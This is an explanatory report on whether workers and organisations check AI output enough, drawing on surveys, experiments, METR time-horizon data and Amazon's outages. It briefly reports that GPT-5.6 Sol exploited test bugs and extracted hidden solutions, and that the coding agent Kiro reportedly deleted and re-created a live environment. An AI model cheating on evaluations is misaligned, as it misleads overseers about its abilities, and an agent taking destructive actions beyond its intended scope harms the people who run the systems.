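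Over the same year, the share of respondents who said their companies were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% at companies with revenue above $1 billion and stayed at 22% at smaller ones. 60% of respondents expected their organisations to invest more in AI over the next year.

Spending more without a visible profit is consistent with herding. But the survey counts how many people report a profit from AI, not its size, so the 37% may be making much more from it than they did a year earlier. Respondents also judge for themselves whether AI caused the profit, and an executive may find it hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

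Senior staff may also see less of the trouble AI causes. Among middle managers and junior staff who used AI at work, 47% reported at least one negative effect, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. The effects included stress, pressure to take on more work and being overwhelmed by the volume of AI output. An executive who rarely has to deal with that output could easily underestimate how much checking it needs. But junior staff may have more stressful jobs anyway, and the survey doesn't show that executives misjudged anything.

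### The case for sellers and early adopters

Sellers can also lose money when AI fails badly. Anthropic's business customers can cancel at any time, so a bank that suffers an embarrassing failure may take years of fees to a competitor. That gives a seller good reason to make its system accurate and to discourage reckless use. But that incentive depends on the customer noticing the failure and blaming the system. If a wrong figure costs the bank money and nobody traces it to the AI's draft, the seller keeps the customer.

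Early adoption can also be a sensible bet. Suppose a trial of AI costs a company $1 million and has a 30% chance of bringing in $5 million. The average return is $1.5 million, so the trial is worth running. But if a thousand companies run it, about 700 will earn nothing from it. McKinsey's 37% therefore doesn't show that the other companies were foolish to try. Some may also be learning things that will be useful later.

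This argument justifies trying AI, but not telling staff to trust it. A bank can run the trial and still have someone read the loan reports that the AI drafts. It needs to, because it can't tell whether the AI is worth using unless it knows how often the drafts are wrong.

### Enthusiastic executives and careful staff

There is little evidence that executives' enthusiasm for AI makes their staff check its work less. The founders in Colaiacovo and Koning's experiment had no work to check. Wiles and colleagues counted missed errors, but they varied what they told managers about the documents' author, not how enthusiastic the managers' own leaders were.

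McKinsey's survey suggests that enthusiasm and care can go together. Tinkoff and colleagues looked at the 6% of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and said it had brought significant value. These respondents were twice as likely as others to say their senior leaders showed commitment to AI. They were also more likely to say their organisations had decided when a person must review AI output, and that performance reviews considered employees' AI use.

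There were only 92 of them, and an enthusiast may be too quick to credit AI with a profit. They also described their organisations' rules, but the survey didn't measure whether staff followed those rules.

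## The view that the danger is overstated

Even if managers and sellers encourage too much confidence in AI, the harm may be smaller than critics fear. People who think the danger is overstated accept that some AI work goes unread, but they doubt that leaving it unread is usually careless or that it makes work worse than it used to be.

They can also cite workers' own accounts. In a survey by the consultancy Blanchard, 82% said they always or often reviewed AI-generated content before using it, and 69% said they edited, verified or adapted it before relying on it. But such answers are weak evidence. In Wiles and colleagues' study, the group of managers who more often claimed to review AI content thoroughly scored no better than the rest when they had real errors to find.

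### When a check costs more than it saves

Suppose a check costs $10 of someone's time, 2% of AI outputs are wrong, and the check finds 75% of the errors. It then finds an error in 1.5% of outputs, so an employer spends about $667 on checking for every error caught. The check pays only if an error costs more than that. In general:

break-even loss = cost of a check ÷ (share of outputs that are wrong × share of errors the check finds)

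A wrong room number in a note about a staff lunch costs much less than the break-even loss of $667, so a worker who sends the note unread is using her time well. As AI improves, more tasks can reasonably go unchecked. If only 0.2% of outputs are wrong, the break-even loss rises to about $6,667.

The formula may even make checking look better than it is, because it assumes that people never wrongly change a correct output, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters often did. If checkers wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, and each change costs as much as one of the AI system's errors, the break-even loss rises to about $1,923. If they wrongly change more than about 1.5%, checking does more harm than good however much an error costs.

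But a worker who finds a full check too expensive can still do a quick one. Suppose a glance at the output costs $1 and finds 40% of the errors. The glance is worthwhile if an error costs more than $125, and a full check is better only if an error costs more than about $1,286.

A more serious difficulty is that the loss from an error may fall on several people, and the worker may count only her own. Suppose one error would cost them these amounts:

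| Who loses | Loss from an error | What the $10 check is worth to them |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | $50 | $0.75 |
| Employer | $400 | $6.00 |
| Customer | $3,000 | $45.00 |
| All three | $3,450 | $51.75 |

The worker won't make the check for her own sake, and her employer has no reason to pay for it. Skipping it is still careless, because the customer bears most of the loss. So unless customers can hold an employer responsible for their losses, the employer's satisfaction with its level of checking doesn't show that the level is right.

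A worker may also misjudge the error rate. If she believes 2% of outputs contain errors when 6% do, she will use a break-even loss of $667 instead of the correct $222.

### How much AI has improved

People have good reason to trust AI more than they did a few years ago. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person.

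METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

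OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 3 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, about 12 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling every four months.

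The latest figures are very uncertain because the models have started to complete even METR's hardest tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Depending on how METR treats this cheating, the model's horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

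Still, even 5 hours is 75 times as long as 4 minutes. METR's measurements also held up reasonably well. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new horizons generally fell within the old margins of error.

### The reliability a job needs

A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, which is far too often for most work that nobody will check. METR therefore also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times in five. When GPT-5 was released, the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours.

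Many jobs need something stricter still. In the break-even example, AI was right 98% of the time. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% reliability, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But the curve gives a rough idea of what happens at high reliability. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is approximately:

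1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons determine k, and the formula then gives a 98% horizon:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 98% horizon (rough extrapolation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | about 1 minute |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | about 20 minutes |

The last column is a new calculation that assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview. It could be far off, but it shows that a 16-hour horizon implies little about work that has to be right nearly every time. Suppose a worker hears that a model can do 16-hour tasks and gives it a 2-hour task. On this curve, the model fails about one time in nine. A $10 check that finds three-quarters of the errors would pay for itself whenever an error costs more than $120.

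The table also supports the optimists, because the 80% horizon grew almost tenfold between the two models. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. A worker who keeps her 2025 habits may be checking some short tasks more than she needs to. There is also evidence, covered in a later section, that people often give AI advice too little weight.

Average success rates can also hide consistent differences between tasks, which a worker could learn. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A worker could safely stop checking the tasks it always got right, though she would first have to check its work for a while to learn which those were.

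Most office work is messier than METR's tests. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a computer scored it. The people METR times on its tasks lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on a project, so a task that takes them 4 hours might take an experienced employee much less time.

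AI companies' own records show that the tasks AI can complete reliably can be much shorter than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 4 hours on METR's chart. His figure for OpenAI includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. These are AI research tasks, which may be harder than most office work, so the figures don't give an error rate for a bank.

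Success also varied by task at OpenAI, where the company's agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs but only 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run its finished models. Work that looks complete can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Progress may also be slower where people most need to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify the answer. METR's newest results (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) include tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one task, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of them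 useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A loan report also calls for judgement, and a person may have to read it to check that part.

### Penalties for using AI

Accenture and some other employers have rewarded staff for using AI, but managers can also penalise workers for using it. If penalties are common, workers have a reason to use AI sparingly and to check its work before their manager sees it.

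Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker tested managers' reactions to employees who use ChatGPT in six studies for The Leadership Quarterly's December 2026 issue. Five were experiments with real payments, and the sixth was a field study of academic supervisors, according to People Matters' *Employees who use ChatGPT may be trusted less by managers*.

In an experiment reported by HealthDay (2026), participants supervised workers hired to write social media posts. The researchers told them whether each worker had used AI, then let them accept the worker's reported hours or ask for verification. Supervisors trusted 68% of the workers who had written the posts themselves and only 24% of those who had used AI.

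Trust here meant believing a worker's timesheet. AI can write a post in seconds, and a supervisor can't tell from reading it how long the worker spent, so doubting the reported hours may have been sensible. The supervisors who asked for verification were checking hours, not looking for mistakes, and the 44-point gap doesn't show that supervisors thought the posts were worse.

Other results are closer to what workers fear. People who were trusted less were also rated lower on performance and suitability for promotion. In the field study, academic supervisors trusted graduate students less the more widely the students used AI. Neither the importance of a task nor the supervisor's own experience with AI consistently reduced the penalty.

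The employer's policy made more difference. When the employer explicitly encouraged AI, the penalty was much smaller and no longer statistically significant, according to People Matters and *Lavoro* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI. HealthDay says the penalty shrank but didn't disappear. These accounts are compatible, because a study can fail to detect a small but real effect. With no policy, the penalty was about as large as when the employer banned AI.

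The penalty for using AI was smallest where employers encouraged its use, which weakens the argument that penalties balance the rewards. Employers that set usage targets are presumably encouraging AI. Penalties may therefore discourage careless use at a firm that has never mentioned AI but do little at one that counts its employees' logins.

People also punish AI users over whom they have no authority. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 491 participants could spend some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had completed a task with or without AI. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied entirely on AI. That is a strong reaction, though strangers in an experiment don't have to work with each other afterwards.

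Entrepreneur's *Did AI Help With the Work?* relays similar stories. An IT worker told his managers that he used AI agents for routine coding, and the managers began to credit AI with all his good work, which delayed his promotion. A healthcare analyst had spent over a year on a project when her manager told senior leaders that she had built it in a minute with AI. Her next review was negative. These are two workers' own accounts, so they can't show how common such treatment is.

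Meyers and colleagues warn that if admitting to AI use is risky, workers may hide it instead of checking more carefully. Entrepreneur reports that many workers already hide their use. Many employees in Visier's survey instead exaggerated theirs, so what workers say may depend on what they think their manager wants to hear.

When workers hide their use of AI, it is harder for anyone else to check their work. Suppose a manager receives 40 reports, ten of them drafted by AI, and has time to read ten carefully. If she knows which ones AI drafted, she can read all ten. If her staff hide it, she has to choose without that information and will read two or three of the AI drafts on average.

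### Mistakes before AI

Long before AI, people wrote wrong figures into loan reports and approved documents they hadn't read. Bainbridge described plant operators who filled in logs without noticing the numbers. Critics who compare AI-assisted work with perfect work will always find that AI falls short, even where it has reduced mistakes.

The few comparisons in earlier sections had mixed results. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did slightly better with imperfect AI than without it, while Huang and colleagues' clinician did slightly worse. Neither result is enough to judge office work in general.

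Skipping review can also matter more when AI wrote the draft, unless the AI makes fewer mistakes than the worker would have made. A worker who writes a report herself has to look at each figure at least once as she types it, but if she sends out an AI draft unread, nobody has looked at the figures.

A lower error rate can still mean more errors. Suppose a bank analyst used to write 100 reports a year, of which 3% contained a serious mistake. With AI she writes 300, and 2% contain one. Her reports are more reliable, but the bank now has six bad ones to deal with instead of three. Whether the bank is better off depends on what the extra 200 reports are worth.

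### Why lists of incidents can't settle the question

Lists of AI failures can show how things go wrong, but not whether AI makes failures more common, because they leave out the work that went well.

Error counts can exaggerate the danger of AI when they ignore how many documents it drafts. Suppose a company uses AI to draft 30,000 documents, while people write 5,000 alone. If its records list 60 serious errors in the AI-drafted documents and 20 in the others, the AI-drafted documents would have three times as many recorded errors but half the error rate, 0.2% compared with 0.4%.

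Even those rates depend on the company finding and recording every error. If it noticed only one in ten AI errors, perhaps because the drafts read so well, the true rate for AI is 2%, five times the rate for people. If it found every AI error but recorded only one in four human errors, the true rate for people is 1.6%, eight times the rate for AI. The list of errors would be the same in both cases. The company may also record an AI system's mistake as a person's if the person hid their use of AI.

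The company would also have to compare AI and people on similar work. Suppose AI makes serious errors in 4% of routine documents and 12% of difficult ones, while people make them in 3% and 10%. People do better on both kinds, but if nine in ten AI documents are routine and only half of the human ones are, the overall error rate is 4.8% for AI and 6.5% for people, so AI looks safer. In Lee and colleagues' survey, workers were particularly likely to rely on AI for routine or lower-stakes tasks, which suggests that this could happen in practice.

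It is also difficult to decide who or what caused an error. If an engineer approves a faulty change that an AI agent wrote, her company can blame the agent, the engineer or the deadline. A later section covers one such dispute, in which Amazon spoke of "user error", alongside the evidence on usage targets.

A fair comparison would randomly assign the same kinds of task to people working with AI and people working without it, under their usual deadlines. Reviewers who didn't know whether AI had been used would count the errors left in the finished work and estimate the harm each would cause. Researchers would also need to record how much work each group finished. To learn whether missed checks caused the difference in errors, they would have to vary how much workers checked, because AI could lower the overall error rate while workers still missed errors that a quick check would have caught.

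## Is the cause trust or the cost of checking?

An employer whose staff check AI work too little needs to know why. If the cause is over-trust, we would expect staff who distrust the system to be checking its work already, and the rest to start once they learn how often it is wrong. If the cause is the time and effort that checking takes, even staff who distrust the system will skip checks, and paying people to check will do more than telling them about errors.

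The two causes are hard to tell apart because, as in Huang and colleagues' model, they multiply. If the bank analyst loses her bonus when the bank finds a serious error, her half-hour reading, which catches half of such errors, is worth this much to her:

| How many drafts she thinks contain a serious error | $1,000 bonus at stake | $5,000 bonus at stake |
|---|---|---|
| One in 5,000 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
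| One in 50 (the true rate) | $10 | $50 |

If she values half an hour of her time at $30, she reads the draft only when she both knows the true rate and has the larger bonus at stake. A researcher who corrected her belief but left the bonus at $1,000, or raised the bonus but left her belief alone, would see no change and might conclude that the factor they changed didn't matter.

### Developers who distrust AI code but don't always check it

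Software developers are useful for testing the trust explanation because most have doubts about AI's code. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 developers worldwide, surveyed in October 2025. Only 4% completely agreed that they trusted AI code to be functionally correct, but just 48% completely agreed that they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's record of changes).

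Complete trust can therefore explain very little of the unchecked code. Even if all of the 4% who fully trusted the code skipped checks, at least another 48% of developers didn't fully trust it and still didn't say they always checked it.

But a developer can over-trust AI without trusting it fully. If she thinks 2% of its changes contain a fault when 10% do, she is still among the 96% who don't fully trust it, but she may check too little because her estimate is too low. To detect this, Sonar would have had to compare developers' estimates with the real fault rate in their code.

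Sonar's way of counting also sharpens the contrast. Developers rated both statements on a five-point scale, and the headline figures separate those who chose "completely agree" from everyone else. A developer who somewhat agreed with both is counted as neither fully trusting AI code nor always checking it, though she may trust it a good deal and check it often. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* drops the word "fully" and reports that 96% don't trust AI code to be correct.

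Sonar has a commercial reason to make the gap look wide because it sells SonarQube, a tool for checking code. In the press release announcing the survey, Sonar (2026) calls itself "the leader in code review and verification".

Some of the other answers fit the explanation that checking takes too much effort. Among the developers, 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it took less. And 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, so many of them know that a quick look can miss faults. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some of his clients complain of "lazy engineering". He blamed pressure to deliver faster, which he said leads developers to give AI too much freedom.

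Some of these developers may have been right to skip a check. Most (88%) said their teams used AI for prototypes and experiments, where a fault may do little harm, although 58% said they also used it for business-critical or mission-critical services. A developer who commits code unchecked may also know that a colleague or an automated test will check it before release.

### Fact-checkers who looked less and still overruled the AI

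*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) used an online fact-checking task to measure what people do when they see an AI system's answer, which surveys can't show. Participants read statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true, and estimated the probability that each was true. They could search the web, and the screen included a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each statement they classified correctly, and more accurate estimates improved their chance of winning $20.

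The AI system, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. They explained this to participants and tested their understanding, so participants had less room for mistaken beliefs about the system than people in most offices do.

In the first stage, 1,501 people assessed 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. In the second, about 2,000 others assessed 40 statements each under five different arrangements. Two of these differed only in whether participants saw the AI's probability for each statement:

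| | AI's probability hidden | AI's probability shown |
|---|---|---|
| Said they used outside sources | 69% | 63% |
| Clicked the search link | 42% | 37% |
| Time per statement | 48 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Correct classifications | 69% | 72% |

People made less effort when they saw the AI's rating of a statement, and became slightly more accurate. They cut their effort most when the rating was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true.

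Someone who weighed the time and effort of checking against its benefit would behave this way. If the AI gives a probability of 50%, a perfect check raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 100%, which is worth 17.5 cents at 35 cents per right answer. If the AI gives 95%, the same check is worth less than 2 cents. Checking less also did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made participants' own information worse mainly on statements the AI rated as very probably false. On those statements, the chance of getting the right answer from that information alone fell by about 3 percentage points.

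The researchers compared participants' accuracy with what they would have achieved by copying the AI. Participants did better than the AI when its ratings were uncertain, and were right 62% of the time on statements it rated 50% likely to be true. But when the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, participants gave its ratings too little weight and would have been more accurate if they had followed them.

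This could have happened because participants underrated the AI or overrated what they had found out for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues used the statements with the AI's probability hidden to estimate how good participants' own information was at each level of effort. They then compared how participants combined this information with the AI's probability to how an ideal reasoner would have. Removing participants' overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time.

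Neither over-trust nor a wish to save effort can alone explain why the participants looked less and also overruled the AI too often. Over-trust would have led them to follow it too often. If they had only wanted to save effort, they could have accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was high, which would have taken no extra effort and made them more accurate. Instead, many seem to have searched briefly or not at all and then relied on their own judgement. So a manager who sees her staff spend little time reviewing AI work can't infer that they trust it.

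These participants were amateurs who saw only a number, so a bank analyst reading a fluent draft might respond differently. Professional radiologists also gave AI too little weight in earlier research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, but they did so because they underrated the AI rather than because they overrated themselves.

The AI system, GPT-4o, is also two years old. It classified 73% of the statements correctly, while Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, gets 86% right and is unsure far less often. If people still look less whenever the AI is sure, they would now do so for most statements.

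### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports another set of experiments in which participants followed AI too readily. It uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

Participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Some participants had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

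In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chat window used it on just over half of the puzzles. When they used it, they gave its answer 80% of the time if that answer was wrong and 93% of the time if it was right.

The 80% figure overstates how often the AI misled people, because those without it got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably fell for the same tempting answer. The drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong, from 46% to 32%, is a better measure. People with AI were also about 12 percentage points more confident in their answers, although the AI was wrong about half the time.

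In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following the AI's wrong answer when they consulted it. This fits the trust explanation, and the experiment measured behaviour, whereas Lee and colleagues' survey relied on self-reports. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the AI and hadn't noticed its mistakes.

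In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which made it harder to think for themselves. If people follow AI because checking is hard, these participants should have followed the AI's wrong answers more often, but they did so 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those without a time limit. When they rejected a wrong answer, though, they were less likely to find the right one themselves. The 72% may also be too low, because the researchers marked a puzzle wrong when time ran out, and some people may have meant to copy the AI but been too slow.

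The third experiment, with 450 people, comes closest to testing a remedy. Shaw and Nave paid about half of them 20 cents for each right answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. The rest got neither bonuses nor feedback. Among people who consulted the AI when it was wrong, those who got both rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

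Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this as an optimistic finding for organisations, but an employer can't tell from it whether to copy the bonuses, the feedback or both. The same people received both, and either could have produced the whole improvement. The bonuses made thinking more worthwhile, which would help if people had been skipping checks because of the effort involved. The feedback let them discover that the AI was often wrong, which corrects over-trust.

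Some of the improvement had nothing to do with AI. Every participant in the third experiment also answered one puzzle without the chat window, and bonuses and feedback helped there too:

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonuses or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Bonuses and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

People with bonuses and feedback were generally better at the puzzles, so they had a better chance of noticing a wrong answer from any source. A wrong AI still lowered their accuracy by 19 percentage points compared with working alone, and lowered the other group's by 12 points. Each person solved only one puzzle without AI, so the difference between those drops could easily be chance, but nothing here suggests that bonuses and feedback made a wrong AI less harmful.

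An office worker also rarely learns within seconds whether she was right, and seldom uses a system that is wrong half the time. If the system made fewer errors, people would learn about them from feedback more slowly, and a bonus for each right answer would give people less reason to check.

### What workers and bankers think

Opinion polls show which explanation people find plausible but can't settle which is correct. In WalkMe's survey, 90% of American workers felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats the gap as a sign of overconfidence and notes that WalkMe sells software meant to close it.

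The two answers are compatible. A worker can be confident of getting a good result on the third attempt, but she has to look at the first two to know they failed. Half of the workers said they had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. That suggests persistence more than blind trust. None of these figures measures whether workers check AI's output.

In the poll of 230 bank professionals, which seems to address the question more directly, deference to the machine (34%) led misaligned incentives (27%) by only about 16 people. The options also overlap, since a reviewer might defer to the machine because she trusts it or because her bank rewards speed.

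Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, which ran the poll, made the same connection. She had expected incentives or a lack of skills to come first, and told American Banker that people whose employer rewards them for speeding through a process will probably defer to the AI. On her view, the problem that some of the 34% named may be caused by the incentives that some of the 27% named.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

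To separate the effect of trust from that of the cost of checking, researchers would have to independently vary what people hear about an AI system's quality and what they earn by checking it. Neither Dell'Acqua nor Shaw and Nave did this. Agarwal and colleagues suggest studying the design of information and pay together.

Suppose researchers gave bank analysts the same 50 AI-drafted loan reports, five of which contained a planted error. They would divide the analysts at random into four groups:

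| | $2 for each error found | $20 for each error found |
|---|---|---|
| Reads about the system's best results | Group A | Group B |
| Reads about the system's failures | Group C | Group D |

Both descriptions could be true, since most systems have successes and failures to report. Before starting, each analyst would estimate how many of the 50 reports contained an error, so the researchers could confirm that the descriptions had changed what people believed. The researchers would give no feedback until the end, because feedback would change those beliefs. They would record how long each analyst spent on a report, whether she opened the company's accounts, how many planted errors she found and how many correct figures she wrongly changed. A small deduction for false alarms would discourage guessing.

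If group C checked much more than group A, correcting beliefs would be enough even when checking pays little. If group B checked much more than A but C did not, the cost of checking would be the main obstacle. If only group D checked carefully, the analysts would be like the one who needed both the true error rate and the larger bonus. Analysts in D might also spend longer on the reports without finding more errors. The problem would then be skill or attention, which neither information nor money would solve.

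Detecting whether information and pay strengthen each other would take a large sample. If each analyst saw only one planted error, the researchers would need nearly 800 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points. Planting five errors for each analyst would reduce that number, but not to a fifth, because an analyst who misses one error is more likely to miss others.

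Even a large experiment couldn't attribute fixed shares of unchecked work to trust and to the cost of checking, because the effect of correcting a worker's belief depends on how much the worker already stands to gain. In the analyst's case, correcting her belief adds $9.90 to the value of a reading when $1,000 is at stake and $49.50 when $5,000 is. A bank that pays well for care might therefore get much more from publishing error rates than one that pays only for speed.

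A one-day experiment would also miss the confidence that reviewers build up over months of good drafts. A bank could instead run the experiment on its own reviewers for half a year, planting errors at a realistic rate and removing them before any report reached a borrower.

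## Do AI usage targets lead to unsafe work?

Amazon wanted most of its software developers to use AI every week, and several of its services failed in the same period. Some reporters blamed the failures on the push to use AI. Most of what the public knows about the failures comes from the Financial Times, whose journalists saw internal documents and spoke to unnamed employees, and from Amazon, which disputes much of the newspaper's reporting.

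An AI usage target can have caused an outage only if engineers used AI because of the target and then skipped a check that would have caught the fault. An outage at a company with a target doesn't show that either happened.

### Targets for use and for output

Amazon's leaders set a goal that 80% of developers use AI each week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Gizmodo reports that they also steered staff towards Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and away from rivals such as Claude Code, which some engineers preferred. Amazon sells Kiro subscriptions to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to promote Kiro and to defend it when something goes wrong.

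A developer can meet a weekly usage target by asking AI one question. Like Accenture's count of logins, the target takes almost no time away from checking work.

Output targets could do more harm than usage targets. People Matters describes an internal document in which Amazon expected most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams to aim for ten times their previous output. Amazon's senior leadership group tracked their progress.

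Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and finishes five changes, each of which takes six hours to make and two to review. If her target rises to 15 changes and she still spends two hours reviewing each, review will take 30 hours. That leaves 40 minutes to make each change, so she must work nine times as fast or spend less time reviewing. This is the multitask problem again, and it would arise even if nobody counted how often she used AI.

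### The December disruption

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in one region. The service shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. Its sources were four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that, in their account, engineers let the AI coding agent Kiro deal with a problem without intervening, and it decided to "delete and re-create the environment" in which the software ran.

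Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also argued that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. Gizmodo reports that the company also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

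Amazon and the newspaper's sources mainly disagree about what to call the cause of the outage. Neither disputes that engineers were using Kiro or that it had too much access. Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* summarises Amazon's position as user error arising from permissions that were broader than expected.

Amazon cited "user error" in defence of Kiro, but careless delegation is also a user error. An AWS spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, and that users decide which actions it may take, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. So if Kiro did delete the environment, somebody had either changed the default or approved the deletion.

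Neither account explains why. The engineers may have trusted Kiro too much, or they may have been in a hurry. They may also not have known how much access it had, in which case even an accurate judgment of how well it codes wouldn't have helped.

Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment. But to show that AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would also have to show that a person was about as likely to delete it. An engineer who has to type the command herself has a moment to reconsider, which she may not have when an agent acts for her.

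Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This suggests that engineers could sometimes get that access before without a colleague's review. Amazon presented the rule as a lesson from a very small event. The harm probably was small, since the tool displays costs, but the same permissions on a payment system could have led to far more harm.

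The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to a later summary of the newspaper's reporting, the incident didn't affect services used by customers, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as affecting AWS.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March, according to Fortune (2026). In the worst, shoppers couldn't check out or see their account information or prices for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently", and turned a regular weekly meeting into a detailed review of what had gone wrong.

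The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting. It described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) also quotes a line about new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reports that someone later deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes. Whoever deleted it may have been hiding an embarrassing cause or correcting a mistake.

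In its reply, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had allowed the engineer's mistake to have a broader effect than it should have. It noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

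Amazon's reply covers one week of outages, whereas Fortune reports that the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's count could be right for that week and still leave open whether AI contributed to the earlier incidents. An "AI-assisted" change also may not contain any AI-written code, since an engineer can ask AI for advice and type the change herself.

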